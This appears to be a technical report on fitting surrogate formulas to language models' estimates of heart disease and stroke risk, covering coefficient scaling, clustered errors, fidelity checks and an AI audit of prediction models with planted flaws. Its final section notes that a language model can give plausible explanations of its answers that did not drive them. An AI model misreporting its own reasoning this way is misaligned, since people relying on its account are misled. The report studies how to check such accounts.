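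Many researchers standardise coefficients instead, by multiplying each one by the standard deviation of its input. This puts all the inputs on one scale, but the result depends on which population the standard deviations come from. Half of the invented patients had chronic kidney disease, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and a standardised GPT-4 coefficient of 6.2. In UK Biobank, where 1.0% of participants had the disease, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the standardised coefficient is 1.2. Kidney disease would seem about a fifth as important, although the formula is the same. A researcher who wants to rank inputs should therefore name the population and report the original coefficients and units.

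### Putting a patient through the formula

Han and colleagues print one of their heart disease prompts in full. The patient is a 64-year-old woman who has never smoked. She has abnormal blood fats and a family history of heart disease, but none of the other conditions. They don't publish the formula's output for her, but it takes a few lines to calculate. For GPT-4, the parts are as follows.

| Part of the formula | Percentage points |
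|---|---|
| Intercept | −65.2 |
| Age (64 × 0.784) | +50.2 |
| Blood pressure of 122/80 | +11.6 |
| Abnormal blood fats | +7.3 |
| LDL cholesterol of 159.5 | +6.4 |
| Family history | +2.9 |
| The other eight measurements | +6.8 |
| Total | about 20 |

The printed example shows three answers for this patient, all 9.5%. Han and colleagues don't name the model that gave them, but all three models' formulas are too high, with Gemini's giving 12%, Claude's 16% and GPT-4's 20%. If the answers came from GPT-4, its formula gives more than twice the risk it is meant to reproduce and puts her at the threshold for high risk.

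A miss of ten points is larger than usual but not extraordinary. The width of the published confidence intervals implies a typical (root mean square) miss of about 6 points for GPT-4, 5 for Claude and 7 for Gemini. R² can be near 0.88 despite misses of this size because the invented patients varied so much in risk.

The formulas can give healthier patients negative risks, which are impossible. One example is a 45-year-old woman who has never smoked and has none of the listed conditions, with a blood pressure of 115/75, a body mass index of 22, a waist-hip ratio of 0.78, HDL of 60, LDL of 100, triglycerides of 80, HbA1c of 5.2%, creatinine of 0.7, uric acid of 4.5 and C-reactive protein of 0.1. By the same calculation, her ten-year risk is about −9% with GPT-4's formula, −5% with Claude's and −11% with Gemini's. Such patients are common. A standard calculator rated 60% of the UK Biobank participants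 as low-risk, and a quarter of those scored below 0.7% on GPT-4's formula, so many of them probably had negative scores.

Fitting a straight line to a curve produces both kinds of error. Suppose a model's estimates rise slowly among healthy patients and steeply among sick ones. The best straight line is then too low at the healthy end and too high for patients somewhat closer to the average. Most of the invented patients had several illnesses, so the healthy woman is far from most of the data.

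### Log-odds, curves and interactions

Fitting the formula to log-odds, as the preeclampsia study did, removes the negative risks. The surrogate becomes

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1\cdot\text{age} + b_2\cdot\text{male} + \dots$$

and solving for the risk gives

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0 + b_1\cdot\text{age} + b_2\cdot\text{male} + \dots)}}$$

which is always between 0 and 1. A coefficient now multiplies the odds. A coefficient of 0.69 doubles them, which raises a risk of 2% to 3.9% and a risk of 30% to 46%. The linear formula for GPT-4 adds 14.6 points for diabetes in both cases.

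The change of scale can also remove much of an interaction. In the earlier example, diabetes added 16 points for patients with kidney disease and 4 points for those without it, a ratio of 4. In log-odds, it adds 1.49 and 1.14, a ratio of only 1.3. Whether two inputs interact, and how strongly, therefore depends partly on the scale the researcher chose.

Log-odds also have drawbacks. They don't exist for an answer of exactly 0% or 100%, so the researcher has to replace such answers with nearby values, such as 0.1% for 0%, and the choice affects the fit. Log-odds also give a lot of weight to differences between small risks. The gap between 0.1% and 0.2% counts as much as the gap between 30% and 46%, though it wouldn't matter to a doctor. The researcher can avoid both problems by fitting the S-shaped formula for $p$ directly to the percentages, so that the computer still minimises the gaps in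 percentage points.

Using log-odds bends the relation in the same way for all inputs. If the effect of one input follows a different curve, the formula needs extra terms for that input. A squared term lets the effect of age grow or shrink steadily, and separate coefficients for age bands can reveal a jump at a particular age. Body mass index probably needs such terms, because a model might raise its estimates for both very thin and very heavy patients. A single linear coefficient would average the two effects, as it would have with the high and low daily rates in the hiring study.

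Waist-hip ratio may need an interaction term with sex, because doctors use a lower cut-off for an unhealthy ratio in women than in men. A ratio of 0.88 is high for a woman and normal for a man. The formulas have a single coefficient for both sexes, so a model that used the two cut-offs correctly could still end up with a small coefficient. Before concluding that GPT-4 or Gemini has incorrect knowledge about waist-hip ratio, a researcher should add a term for sex multiplied by the ratio. Terms for diabetes multiplied by HbA1c and for kidney disease multiplied by creatinine would show whether the blood tests matter more when the prompt rules out the disease. There is a medical reason for each of these terms, and 20,000 scenarios are enough data to estimate a few of them.

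When the target returns a choice instead of a number, the surrogate usually predicts the log-odds of that choice. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 language models that chose the better of two responses to the same question and also compared the two on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness. For each model, it fitted a formula for the log-odds of the overall choice, with one weight per attribute. For the 19 models analyzed in detail, the formulas predicted about 82% of held-out choices.

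Cao and colleagues also checked how much the weights depended on the sample. They split the data in half, fitted the weights on each half and correlated the two sets. After a standard correction for the smaller samples, the correlations were between 0.911 and 0.986. The average correlation between different models' weights was only 0.609, so most of the differences between models were real and not sampling noise.

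Comparing the coefficients from two halves of the data is easy, but it doesn't test the form of the equation. If the formula lacks an important interaction, both halves will give nearly the same misleading coefficient. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the language models they study may rely on interactions, or may weigh an attribute differently from one question to the next.

### Why ten answers are not ten cases

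Han and colleagues entered all ten answers for each patient as separate rows, so the regression had 200,000 rows. They calculated their confidence intervals as if each row were independent of the others. But a patient's ten rows contain the same age, blood pressure and other inputs, and the ten answers are nearly the same at a temperature of zero. If the formula's prediction is ten points too high for one patient, it will be about ten points too high in all ten rows.

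The extra rows don't bias the coefficients. Because every patient has the same number of rows, averaging each patient's ten answers and fitting 20,000 rows would give the same formula. The only problem is that the intervals are too narrow.

A clustered standard error corrects this by treating all the answers to one scenario as a group. Let $x_i$ be the distance of an input from its mean in scenario $i$, and let $e_{ir}$ be the formula's miss on answer $r$. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the estimated variance of the coefficient is approximately

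$$\frac{\sum_i x_i^2\sum_r e_{ir}^2}{\big(\sum_i 10\,x_i^2\big)^2}\ \text{ without clustering and }\ \frac{\sum_i x_i^2\big(\sum_r e_{ir}\big)^2}{\big(\sum_i 10\,x_i^2\big)^2}\ \text{ with it.}$$

Only the clustered version adds up the ten misses before squaring. If the misses are independent, positive and negative ones partly cancel, and the two versions agree on average. If all ten equal $e$, the unclustered version has $10e^2$ where the clustered version has $100e^2$. The clustered variance is then ten times larger, and the confidence interval is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times wider.

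Most cases fall between these extremes. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a formula from survey statistics called Kish's design effect, which gives the factor by which the variance grows:

$$1+\rho\,(n-1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers per scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses on two answers to the same scenario.

The table shows the published intervals and what they become if the ten answers are identical. Han and colleagues do not report the values in the right-hand column, which are calculated from the published intervals.

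| Coefficient | Published 95% interval | Interval if the ten answers are identical |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, GPT-4 | 14.51 to 14.62 | 14.39 to 14.73 |
| Waist-hip ratio, Claude | 3.73 to 4.16 | 3.27 to 4.62 |
| Waist-hip ratio, GPT-4 | 0.14 to 0.71 | −0.49 to 1.34 |
| Uric acid, GPT-4 | 0.014 to 0.056 | −0.031 to 0.101 |
| Uric acid, Claude | 0.038 to 0.069 | 0.004 to 0.102 |
| Uric acid, Gemini | −0.071 to −0.021 | −0.125 to 0.033 |

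The large effects hardly change, but three of the small ones can no longer be distinguished from zero. One of these is Gemini's coefficient for uric acid, which seemed to contradict the medical literature. With the wider interval, the data don't establish that Gemini's estimates fall as uric acid rises. The 9.3-fold difference between Claude's and GPT-4's coefficients for waist-hip ratio also means little, because the smaller coefficient could be zero.

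The answers weren't identical, so the right-hand column slightly overstates the correction. But Gemini's interval includes zero when $\rho$ exceeds about 0.27. A lower $\rho$ would require Gemini's repeated answers about one patient to have a standard deviation of more than 6 percentage points at a temperature of zero, which is hard to believe. Clustering the answers that Han and colleagues published would settle the matter. The kidney and lung experiments don't have this problem, because they used one answer per patient.

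Researchers who test language models on exam-style questions also make the mistake of treating related answers as independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that clustering made the standard error 3.05 times larger on a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times larger on another. For repeated answers to one question, it recommends averaging them and calculating the standard error from the averages. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing models, uses a bootstrap that randomly draws whole groups of answers instead of single ones. For a surrogate, this means drawing 20,000 scenarios with replacement, keeping all ten answers for each, refitting the formula, and repeating this many times to see how much the coefficients vary.

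*Framing the Narrative* (2026) applied the correction to a regression much like a surrogate, in which each of up to 2,700 invented biographies came with up to 116 survey questions. Answers could be related because they shared a biography or a question, so the researchers clustered the standard errors by both. The coefficients stayed the same. The large effect of political ideology remained statistically significant, but several small coefficients for race and age did not.

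Clustering standard errors works well with 20,000 groups but badly with a few. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that ordinary clustered errors can be too small with fewer than about 20 groups, and recommends versions that correct for small samples. This affects a researcher who clusters by prompt wording but tests only ten wordings.

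### What the prompt leaves out

Han and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 experiment with shorter lists of risk factors. The shortest had the eight non-race inputs of the Pooled Cohort Equations: age, sex, diabetes, blood pressure treatment, smoking, systolic blood pressure, total cholesterol and HDL. They then added three groups of inputs, separately and together. The first group was physical measurements: diastolic blood pressure, body mass index and waist-hip ratio. The second was medical history: abnormal blood fats, atrial fibrillation, chronic kidney disease and family history. The third was blood tests: LDL, triglycerides, HbA1c, creatinine, uric acid and C-reactive protein.

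| Risk factors included | Male | Diabetes | Blood pressure treatment | Current smoker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight basic factors | 13.5 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| With physical measurements | 11.6 | 11.6 | 4.1 | 8.8 |
| With blood tests | 8.7 | 12.2 | 5.5 | 10.1 |
| With medical history | 8.4 | 14.7 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| All 20 factors | 6.2 | 14.6 | 9.0 | 5.4 |

The coefficient for male sex falls by more than half when the list is complete. Since the inputs were independent, GPT-4's answers must have changed, as the previous section explained. R² stayed at 0.816 or above for every list, which supports this. It would have fallen below 0.7 if the researchers had kept the long prompts and only dropped the four medical history items from the regression.

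A likely explanation is that GPT-4 infers what the prompt leaves out. If a prompt doesn't mention kidney disease or LDL, the word "male" can raise the estimate by making kidney disease and high LDL seem more likely. When the prompt gives those facts, GPT-4 has less to infer from "male".

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, observed this kind of inference directly. They asked GPT-4o-mini to play a shopper and set the prices of 40 grocery products at random, from zero to twice the regular price. When the current price was higher, the model gave higher answers for the price the shopper had paid last time, the price of a competing product, and the number of days until the product expired. Because the prices were random, none of these answers should have depended on them. The simulated shoppers also became more willing to buy as the price rose, up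 to a point, whereas about 1,000 real people bought less at higher prices.

The same test would work for heart disease. A researcher could give GPT-4 the short description of a patient, ask it to fill in the LDL or the chance of kidney disease, and check whether the answers differ between men and women. Han and colleagues did not run this test, so the inference remains a hypothesis.

Another possible explanation is that naming a fact in the prompt makes the model give it too much weight. When Gui and Toubia added the price of a competing product to the prompt, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and never otherwise. Real shoppers often ignore such comparisons. A prompt that names 20 risk factors could similarly draw weight away from sex.

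The table is evidence against the simplest version of this, in which only the number of facts matters. The content of the added facts evidently mattered more. Adding three physical measurements lowered the coefficient for male sex by 1.9 points, and adding four medical history items lowered it by 5.1. When the prompt already included the blood tests, adding the physical measurements barely changed the coefficient (8.7 and 8.6).

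Neither explanation accounts for the increase in the diabetes coefficient, which may come from fitting the risks in percentage points. Half of the invented patients now had kidney disease and half had atrial fibrillation, so the average risk was probably higher. If the effect of a condition on GPT-4's estimates is closer to multiplying the odds than to adding a fixed number of percentage points, each condition adds more points when the starting risk is higher. Refitting all the lists in log-odds would show how much of the increase remains.

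Some changes in a coefficient come from which other variables are in the formula, not from the language model. The coefficient for HDL, the "good" cholesterol, is −0.094 with the eight basic factors and −0.010 with all 20. The short formula holds total cholesterol constant, so if HDL rises, some other blood fat must fall. The long formula includes LDL separately and holds it constant when HDL rises. Raising HDL by one unit and lowering LDL by one unit changes the long formula's output by −0.050, which is a fairer comparison with −0.094. About half of the apparent change therefore comes from what each formula holds constant.

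Both coefficients for male sex are correct for their own prompts. The coefficient of 13.5 is the average effect of the word "male", including whatever GPT-4 infers from it, when the prompt gives only the basic facts. The coefficient of 6.2 is the effect when the prompt also gives the blood tests and medical history. A researcher who wants to know how GPT-4 will treat patients at a clinic should use prompts that include the same facts as the clinic's, and should publish the full list of those facts with the coefficients.

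Gui and Toubia suggest telling the model how the experiment works, for example that the price was drawn at random from a given range. This brought the simulated purchases closer to those of real people for every model they tested, with improvements from 1% to more than 60%. For heart disease, the prompt would explain that each feature was chosen independently of the others. That might reduce the inferences, but no doctor would write such a prompt, so the coefficients would describe a situation that never occurs in practice.

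### The stroke experiment

Han and colleagues used the same method for the ten-year risk of stroke, with 19 risk factors, 20,000 invented patients and ten answers per patient from each model. They dropped four measurements from the heart disease list and added heart failure, coronary artery disease and peripheral vascular disease. R² was between 0.801 and 0.876, and every coefficient had the same sign in all three models, but the sizes differed a lot. Atrial fibrillation is a major cause of stroke because clots can form in the heart and travel to the brain. It had the largest coefficient of any condition for Claude (9.8 points) and Gemini (6.1). For GPT-4 it added only 4.0 points, less than heart failure (8.1), diabetes (7.3), kidney disease (5.5) or coronary artery disease (5.2). GPT-4 had added 7.0 points for atrial fibrillation when estimating the risk of heart disease, so it gave the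 condition less weight for stroke, even though atrial fibrillation is more closely tied to stroke than to heart disease.

Han and colleagues report that Gemini's formula for stroke gave UK Biobank participants an average risk of 9.9%, but the printed coefficients give about 3% for someone with the cohort's typical values, so one of the published figures must be wrong.

The stroke formulas do better than the heart disease formulas on the printed example, a 45-year-old woman who smokes and has high blood pressure and kidney disease. They give 8.9% for GPT-4, 14.5% for Claude and 8.7% for Gemini. The three printed answers, again not labeled by model, are 14.1%, 8.2% and 5.2%.

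## Checking that the surrogate is faithful to the model

The heart disease formulas' estimates typically differ from the language models' answers by 5 to 7 percentage points. The importance of these errors depends on which patients they affect, so researchers need to compare the surrogate's answers with the language model's. This comparison does not test whether the surrogate predicts who actually falls ill.

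A surrogate can do well on one of these questions and badly on the other. Goldberg's formulas predicted diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists they imitated. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports the opposite: linear surrogates that closely matched a neural network's output but predicted the data less accurately than the network did. Some did worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) concludes that researchers must assess fidelity and real-world accuracy separately, because a faithful surrogate may also copy its target's errors.

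### Measuring fidelity

The R² from the original fit is slightly too high, because regression chooses the coefficients that best fit those scenarios. A fairer test is to set aside a fifth of the scenarios, fit the formula to the rest, and calculate R² on the fifth set aside. Han and colleagues report R² only for the data they fitted. With 20,000 scenarios and 22 numbers to estimate, the difference should be less than 0.001, so the omission does little harm, but it would matter in a study with only 129 scenarios, like the one on preeclampsia. A regression with 22 coefficients and an R² of 0.80 on 129 scenarios would typically reach only about 0.71 on new ones.

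If there are several answers per scenario, all the answers to one scenario must go into the same part of the data. Otherwise the test includes scenarios whose answers helped to fit the formula.

Even a proper test set can miss large errors if it has the same unusual mix of patients as the original data. Only one in 64 of the invented heart patients had none of the six medical history items, or about 60 in a test set of 4,000. A surrogate could be badly wrong about all of them and still have a high R². A researcher who wants to apply the surrogate to ordinary patients should draw a second test set with a realistic mix and run the language model on those scenarios too.

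R² has no units, so it doesn't tell a doctor how large the misses are. The root mean square error (RMSE) does:

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2}$$

where $m$ is the number of test scenarios. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 16 points, an RMSE of 6 gives an R² of 0.86. If the answers have a standard deviation of only 8 points, the same RMSE gives 0.44. The mean absolute error, which averages the misses without squaring them, gives less weight to a few very large ones. Where doctors act on a cut-off, such as a risk of 7.5%, it is also useful to report how often the surrogate and the target fall on the same side of it.

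Matching averages don't show that a surrogate is faithful to the model. In the lung experiment, the estimates of forced vital capacity from GPT-4 and its surrogates had the same average, but linear regression with an intercept guarantees this on the data used for fitting. It also makes the misses average zero within every category that has its own coefficient. In the eight-patient example at the start of the report, the average miss was zero among smokers and among patients with diabetes, yet the formula was one point too high for every smoker without diabetes.

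Researchers should check the surrogate's fidelity within groups defined by combinations of features, such as Black women over 70, and within ranges of continuous inputs. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a similar practice for classifiers, in which researchers calculate fidelity separately for each class when some classes are rare.

Another check is to draw new scenarios, refit the formula and see whether the coefficients change. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, measured this kind of stability for local surrogates. They explained the same case $R$ times with different random variants and compared the resulting lists of coefficients, $E_1,\dots,E_R$:

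$$\text{Stability}=\frac{1}{\binom{R}{2}}\sum_{r<r'}\frac{E_r\cdot E_{r'}}{\lVert E_r\rVert\,\lVert E_{r'}\rVert}$$

Each term is the cosine similarity between two lists of coefficients, which is 1 when both lists are in the same proportions. On a dataset of Californian house prices, linear surrogates for a neural network had a stability of 0.999 but an R² of only 0.297, so they gave almost the same poor explanation every time. Surrogates built from neural decision trees, which have gradual splits instead of sharp ones, were slightly less stable (0.973) but far more faithful (R² of 0.960).

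To check whether a surrogate misses curves or interactions, a researcher can fit a more flexible one to the same scenarios and compare the two on the test set. In the hiring study, a random forest fitted only slightly better than the simple sum. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, found a larger gap for local surrogates of conventional classifiers. Their formulas could bend at chosen values of an input, and had an RMSE 32% lower on average than straight-line formulas that used a similar sampling method. But on another set of house prices, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's neural trees, though more flexible, fitted worse than the linear surrogates, with an R² of 0.713 compared with 0.865.

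If a flexible surrogate also fits badly, the cause may be random variation in the target's answers, which no formula can reproduce. This variation can be measured by giving the target the same scenarios repeatedly. If single answers have a standard deviation of 16 points across all scenarios and 4 points between repeats of one scenario, the highest possible R² is $1-4^2/16^2$, or 0.94.

These checks can also catch programming errors. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes an error in which reading the most obvious entry in a program's output reversed every local model. The resulting surrogate predicted the black box less accurately than a constant would have.

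### The UK Biobank test

Han and colleagues tested their heart disease formulas on the records of 357,113 UK Biobank participants with no earlier heart attack or ischaemic stroke. Within ten years, 22,866 of them (6.4%) had one.

The researchers scored the formulas with the C-index, the chance that, of two people, the one who fell ill earlier had the higher predicted risk. Suppose patient A has a heart attack in year 2, patient B has one in year 7, and patient C stays healthy for ten years. If a formula predicts risks of 12%, 15% and 5%, it ranks A and B in the wrong order but gets the other two pairs right, for a C-index of 2/3. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

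The table compares the three surrogates with two standard tools, the Pooled Cohort Equations and the Framingham Risk Score. The last column gives each surrogate's diabetes coefficient divided by its age coefficient.

| | C-index | Average predicted risk, % | Years of age that add as much risk as diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 surrogate | 0.736 | 13.7 | 18.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet surrogate | 0.740 | 11.8 | 13.2 |
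| Gemini 1.5 Pro surrogate | 0.732 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 0.727 | 7.9 | |
| Framingham Risk Score | 0.720 | 14.2 | |

Han and colleagues fitted all three surrogates without any patient outcomes, yet the surrogates ranked people slightly better than the standard tools did. Their advantage over the Pooled Cohort Equations came from extra information. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the eight non-race inputs of those equations, the resulting surrogate scored 0.724, slightly below the equations.

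The C-index depends only on the order of the predictions. Doubling every predicted risk would leave it unchanged, so the GPT-4 surrogate could rank people well even though its average prediction was more than twice the observed rate. Part of that gap may arise because the prompt referred to cardiovascular disease in general, while the test counted only heart attacks and ischaemic strokes.

Han and colleagues ran the test because they considered predictive performance essential to the relevance of the explanation. They argue that any insights from a surrogate that predicted poorly "would reflect a failed approximation". But a surrogate would also predict poorly if it perfectly reproduced a language model that had encoded false medical information, and it would then be an excellent explanation of that model. The researchers also never asked the language models about the UK Biobank participants,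 so the test has no answers from the models to compare with the surrogates' output.

Good predictions don't confirm the coefficients either, because formulas with very different coefficients can predict almost equally well. Diabetes has the same weight as 18.6 years of age in GPT-4's formula and 7.9 years in Gemini's, yet the two formulas' C-indices differ by only 0.004.

The stroke experiment is an even clearer case of different formulas predicting about equally well. Atrial fibrillation had the same weight as 9 years of age in GPT-4's formula, 17 in Gemini's and 26 in Claude's. Among 370,149 UK Biobank participants, the three formulas had C-indices of 0.711, 0.712 and 0.713, compared with 0.712 for a standard stroke calculator.

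One reason is that most conditions are rare in UK Biobank. A coefficient for diabetes can change the order of two people only if one has diabetes and the other doesn't, which is true of about 9% of random pairs. For chronic kidney disease, the figure is 2%, so even a large error in its coefficient would leave most of the ranking unchanged.

### Why crude weights predict well

Psychologists ran into the same problem with formulas fitted to human judges. Goldberg and others had concluded that the formulas beat the judges by applying the judges' own policy more consistently. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, pointed out that this conclusion required a comparison with randomly chosen weights, which should predict less well if the fitted weights captured a judge's expertise.

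Dawes and Corrigan had made that comparison with data from five studies. They put the input variables on a common scale and decided in advance whether each should raise or lower the prediction. Then they drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times per study. They also tried weighting every variable equally. The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and the true values.

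| What was predicted | Judges | Formulas fitted to the judges | Random weights with the right signs | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
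| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The random weights beat the judges' formulas in three of the five studies, and equal weights beat them in all five. The first row uses Goldberg's data, so his formulas' small advantage over the psychologists doesn't show that the formulas captured how the psychologists weighed the evidence.

This happens because weighted sums of the same variables tend to be strongly correlated when the signs of their weights match. Take two uncorrelated variables $X$ and $Y$, each with a variance of 1. The sum $X+2Y$ gives $Y$ twice the weight of $X$, and $2X+Y$ does the reverse. Each sum has a variance of $1+4=5$, and their covariance is $2+2=4$, so their correlation is $4/5$, or 0.80. If $X$ and $Y$ have a correlation of 0.5, which is common when both are signs of poor health, the correlation between the sums rises to 0.93. Dawes calls this a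 "flat maximum", meaning that predictions stay nearly as good when the weights move some distance from their best values.

The inputs are more correlated in real people than in the invented heart patients, so two different surrogates will usually agree more closely about real people. A real population is therefore a poor test of which surrogate has the right coefficients.

Han and colleagues could run Dawes's comparison on UK Biobank by keeping the signs of GPT-4's coefficients and drawing their sizes at random. Age predicts heart disease much better than most other inputs, so random weights might do worse than they did in Dawes's examples. If GPT-4's surrogate clearly outperformed the random weights, that would be evidence that GPT-4's answers contain useful information about the relative importance of the risk factors. This still wouldn't show that any particular coefficient matched GPT-4's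 answers.

### An audit with planted flaws

A researcher can test an explanation method more directly by hiding something in the target and checking whether the method finds it. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, did this with 32 statistical models that predict what happens to stroke patients. The auditor was a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had to work out what each target computed by sending it invented patients and examining the results.

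Liu and Yang used the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. They trained the prediction models on patients from the earlier part of the trial, using 25 facts recorded at enrolment, such as age, blood pressure and neurological symptoms. They trained four kinds of model for each of two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months, giving eight clean models.

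They then made three flawed copies of each clean model by adding a function to its log-odds:

- One copy gave a subgroup of patients a risk that was too low, by 1.0 in log-odds. This would turn a risk of 30% into 14%. The subgroups contained 6% to 13% of the training patients.
- Another reversed the effect of an established risk factor, so that, for example, drowsiness lowered the predicted risk of death.
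- The third had a sudden jump or drop of 1.0 in log-odds at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, without knowing which had flaws. It could run calculations and obtain predictions but could not see the models' parameters. Each audit had to produce a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships, in a format that a program could check. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging before the first audit. A typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 calls to the calculator.

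For comparison, they fitted a conventional surrogate with 42 terms. The table shows how well both kinds of surrogate reproduced the models' log-odds for real patients from the later part of the trial.

| Audited model | R², GPT-6 Astra | R², conventional | Average miss in log-odds, GPT-6 Astra | Average miss in log-odds, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
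| Explainable boosting machine (a sum of fitted curves) | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 | 0.302 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.126 | 0.186 |

An average miss of 0.126 is small: it would change a risk of 30% to about 33%. In the first row, both values of R² are close to 0.99, but the conventional surrogate's average miss is nearly eight times as large, so researchers should report misses as well as R².

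Access to a model's parameters made little difference. When GPT-6 Astra could inspect the two clean neural networks directly, the mean R² was 0.951, compared with 0.947 from queries alone.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models, and in 68 of those it listed the flaw first. All three failures were on one model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder, the weakest of the effects they reversed. Since the three audits of each model always agreed on whether the flaw was found, the result is based on 24 independent cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%.

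The lists of problems were much less reliable. GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems, and a program could check 1,089 of them. A report of a sudden step or a mispredicted subgroup passed if the effect averaged at least 0.25 in log-odds, and a report of a reversed risk factor passed if the factor's average effect had the wrong sign. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% of the reports to fail, but 60% did. After seeing this result, they examined the failures more closely.

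| Result of the check | Reports | Share of checkable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present in the model, but below the threshold | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failed reports therefore described something real but small. Nearly all of the effects below the threshold were steps in the two kinds of model whose predictions move in steps by design. These effects had a median size of 0.15, enough to raise a risk of 30% to 33%. But Liu and Yang chose these categories after seeing the data and set no minimum size, so the second row includes some steps too small to matter. On clean models, GPT-6 Astra listed an average of 17 problems per audit, and the first problem on the list often did not exist. A user would have had to sort through many minor or mistaken reports to learn that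 nothing serious was wrong.

A simple script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. The script had major advantages, because Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of flaw, gave it a list of established risk factors, and had it measure problems the same way the check did. GPT-6 Astra had to supply the medical knowledge and the search method itself. However, its prompt also named the three kinds of flaw, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra would notice a kind it hadn't been told about.

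The audit also shows that a surrogate can be faithful to its model and still be wrong about patients. From the eight clean models, GPT-6 Astra extracted 601 relationships that were not established medical knowledge. Only 11% held in later patients, compared with 6% of random pairs of variables. After Liu and Yang kept only the relationships that also held in the training data, the share rose to 33%, about the same as for candidates from an ordinary regression search (30%). The prediction models had learned a lot of noise, and the surrogates were faithful enough to reproduce it.

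### What carries over to language models

The high R² values are not a realistic target for surrogates of language models. The stroke models took 25 numbers as input and always returned the same output for the same patient, and GPT-6 Astra could obtain predictions for large batches of patients in one call. A language model's answers also depend on the prompt's wording, vary between repeats and cluster at round numbers, so a surrogate that includes only the patient's features can't fully reproduce them.

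The planting method is easier to transfer. After a researcher collects a language model's answers, a program can alter some of them before a colleague fits the surrogate. In the kidney experiment, for example, it could raise the eGFR by 10% for Black women over 60. If the colleague can't find the change, the analysis would have missed a real bias of that kind. This test needs no further queries to the language model.

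Han and colleagues' kidney formula would fail it, because it applies a single race multiplier to all Black patients. The researcher should plant effects of several sizes, since Liu and Yang's were mostly large. The smallest effect that the colleague reliably finds fairly indicates what the study could have detected.

Liu and Yang also recommend checking each reported problem on the model before a person reads it. A researcher can check a surprising coefficient the same way, by giving the language model new scenarios, which requires no data on real patients.

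### Fidelity against readability

GPT-6 Astra's surrogates were more faithful than the conventional ones partly because they were longer. They had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in the conventional surrogate, and about 25 of the 128 were products of two inputs. The extra terms reduced the unexplained variation from 4.1% to 2.4%. Liu and Yang acknowledge that a clinician can't take in such a formula at a glance.

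A long surrogate is also hard to interpret because one input can appear in several terms. In the heart disease formulas, age has one coefficient, so a reader can see at once how much ten more years add. In a long surrogate, age may have a linear term, several bends and products with other inputs. The reader then has to specify a patient and calculate the risk twice to find the effect of ten more years. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* limits its own surrogates to one curve per input, because a test with more flexible surrogates would measure their capacity instead of the content of the explanation.

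There is no agreed R² above which a short formula is good enough. In the eight-patient example, a formula with an R² of 0.98 had a smoking coefficient that was wrong for every patient. The acceptable error depends on the use. A formula without interaction terms was enough to show that GPT-4 raised its kidney estimates for Black patients by about 15% on average, but someone who wants to rule out bias in smaller groups needs those terms.

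Researchers can publish a short surrogate for people to read and use a longer one to find where the short one is wrong. For example, they could calculate the effect of diabetes for several thousand realistic patients with the long surrogate, then report the average and range beside the short formula's single coefficient. If the effect ranges from 4 to 16 points, the reader knows not to apply the average of 10 to every patient.

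## Testing the surrogate by intervention and against the model's own account

Asking a language model which inputs mattered takes one question instead of 20,000 scenarios, but the model can give a plausible reason that had no effect on its answer. Researchers check these self-reports by comparing them with a surrogate fitted to the model's answers, or by changing one input and asking the original question again. Changing an input also tests the surrogate.

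### Why a self-report needs checking

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust people's explanations of their own choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) trace much of the doubt to Nisbett and Wilson, who argued that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and often make up explanations afterwards.

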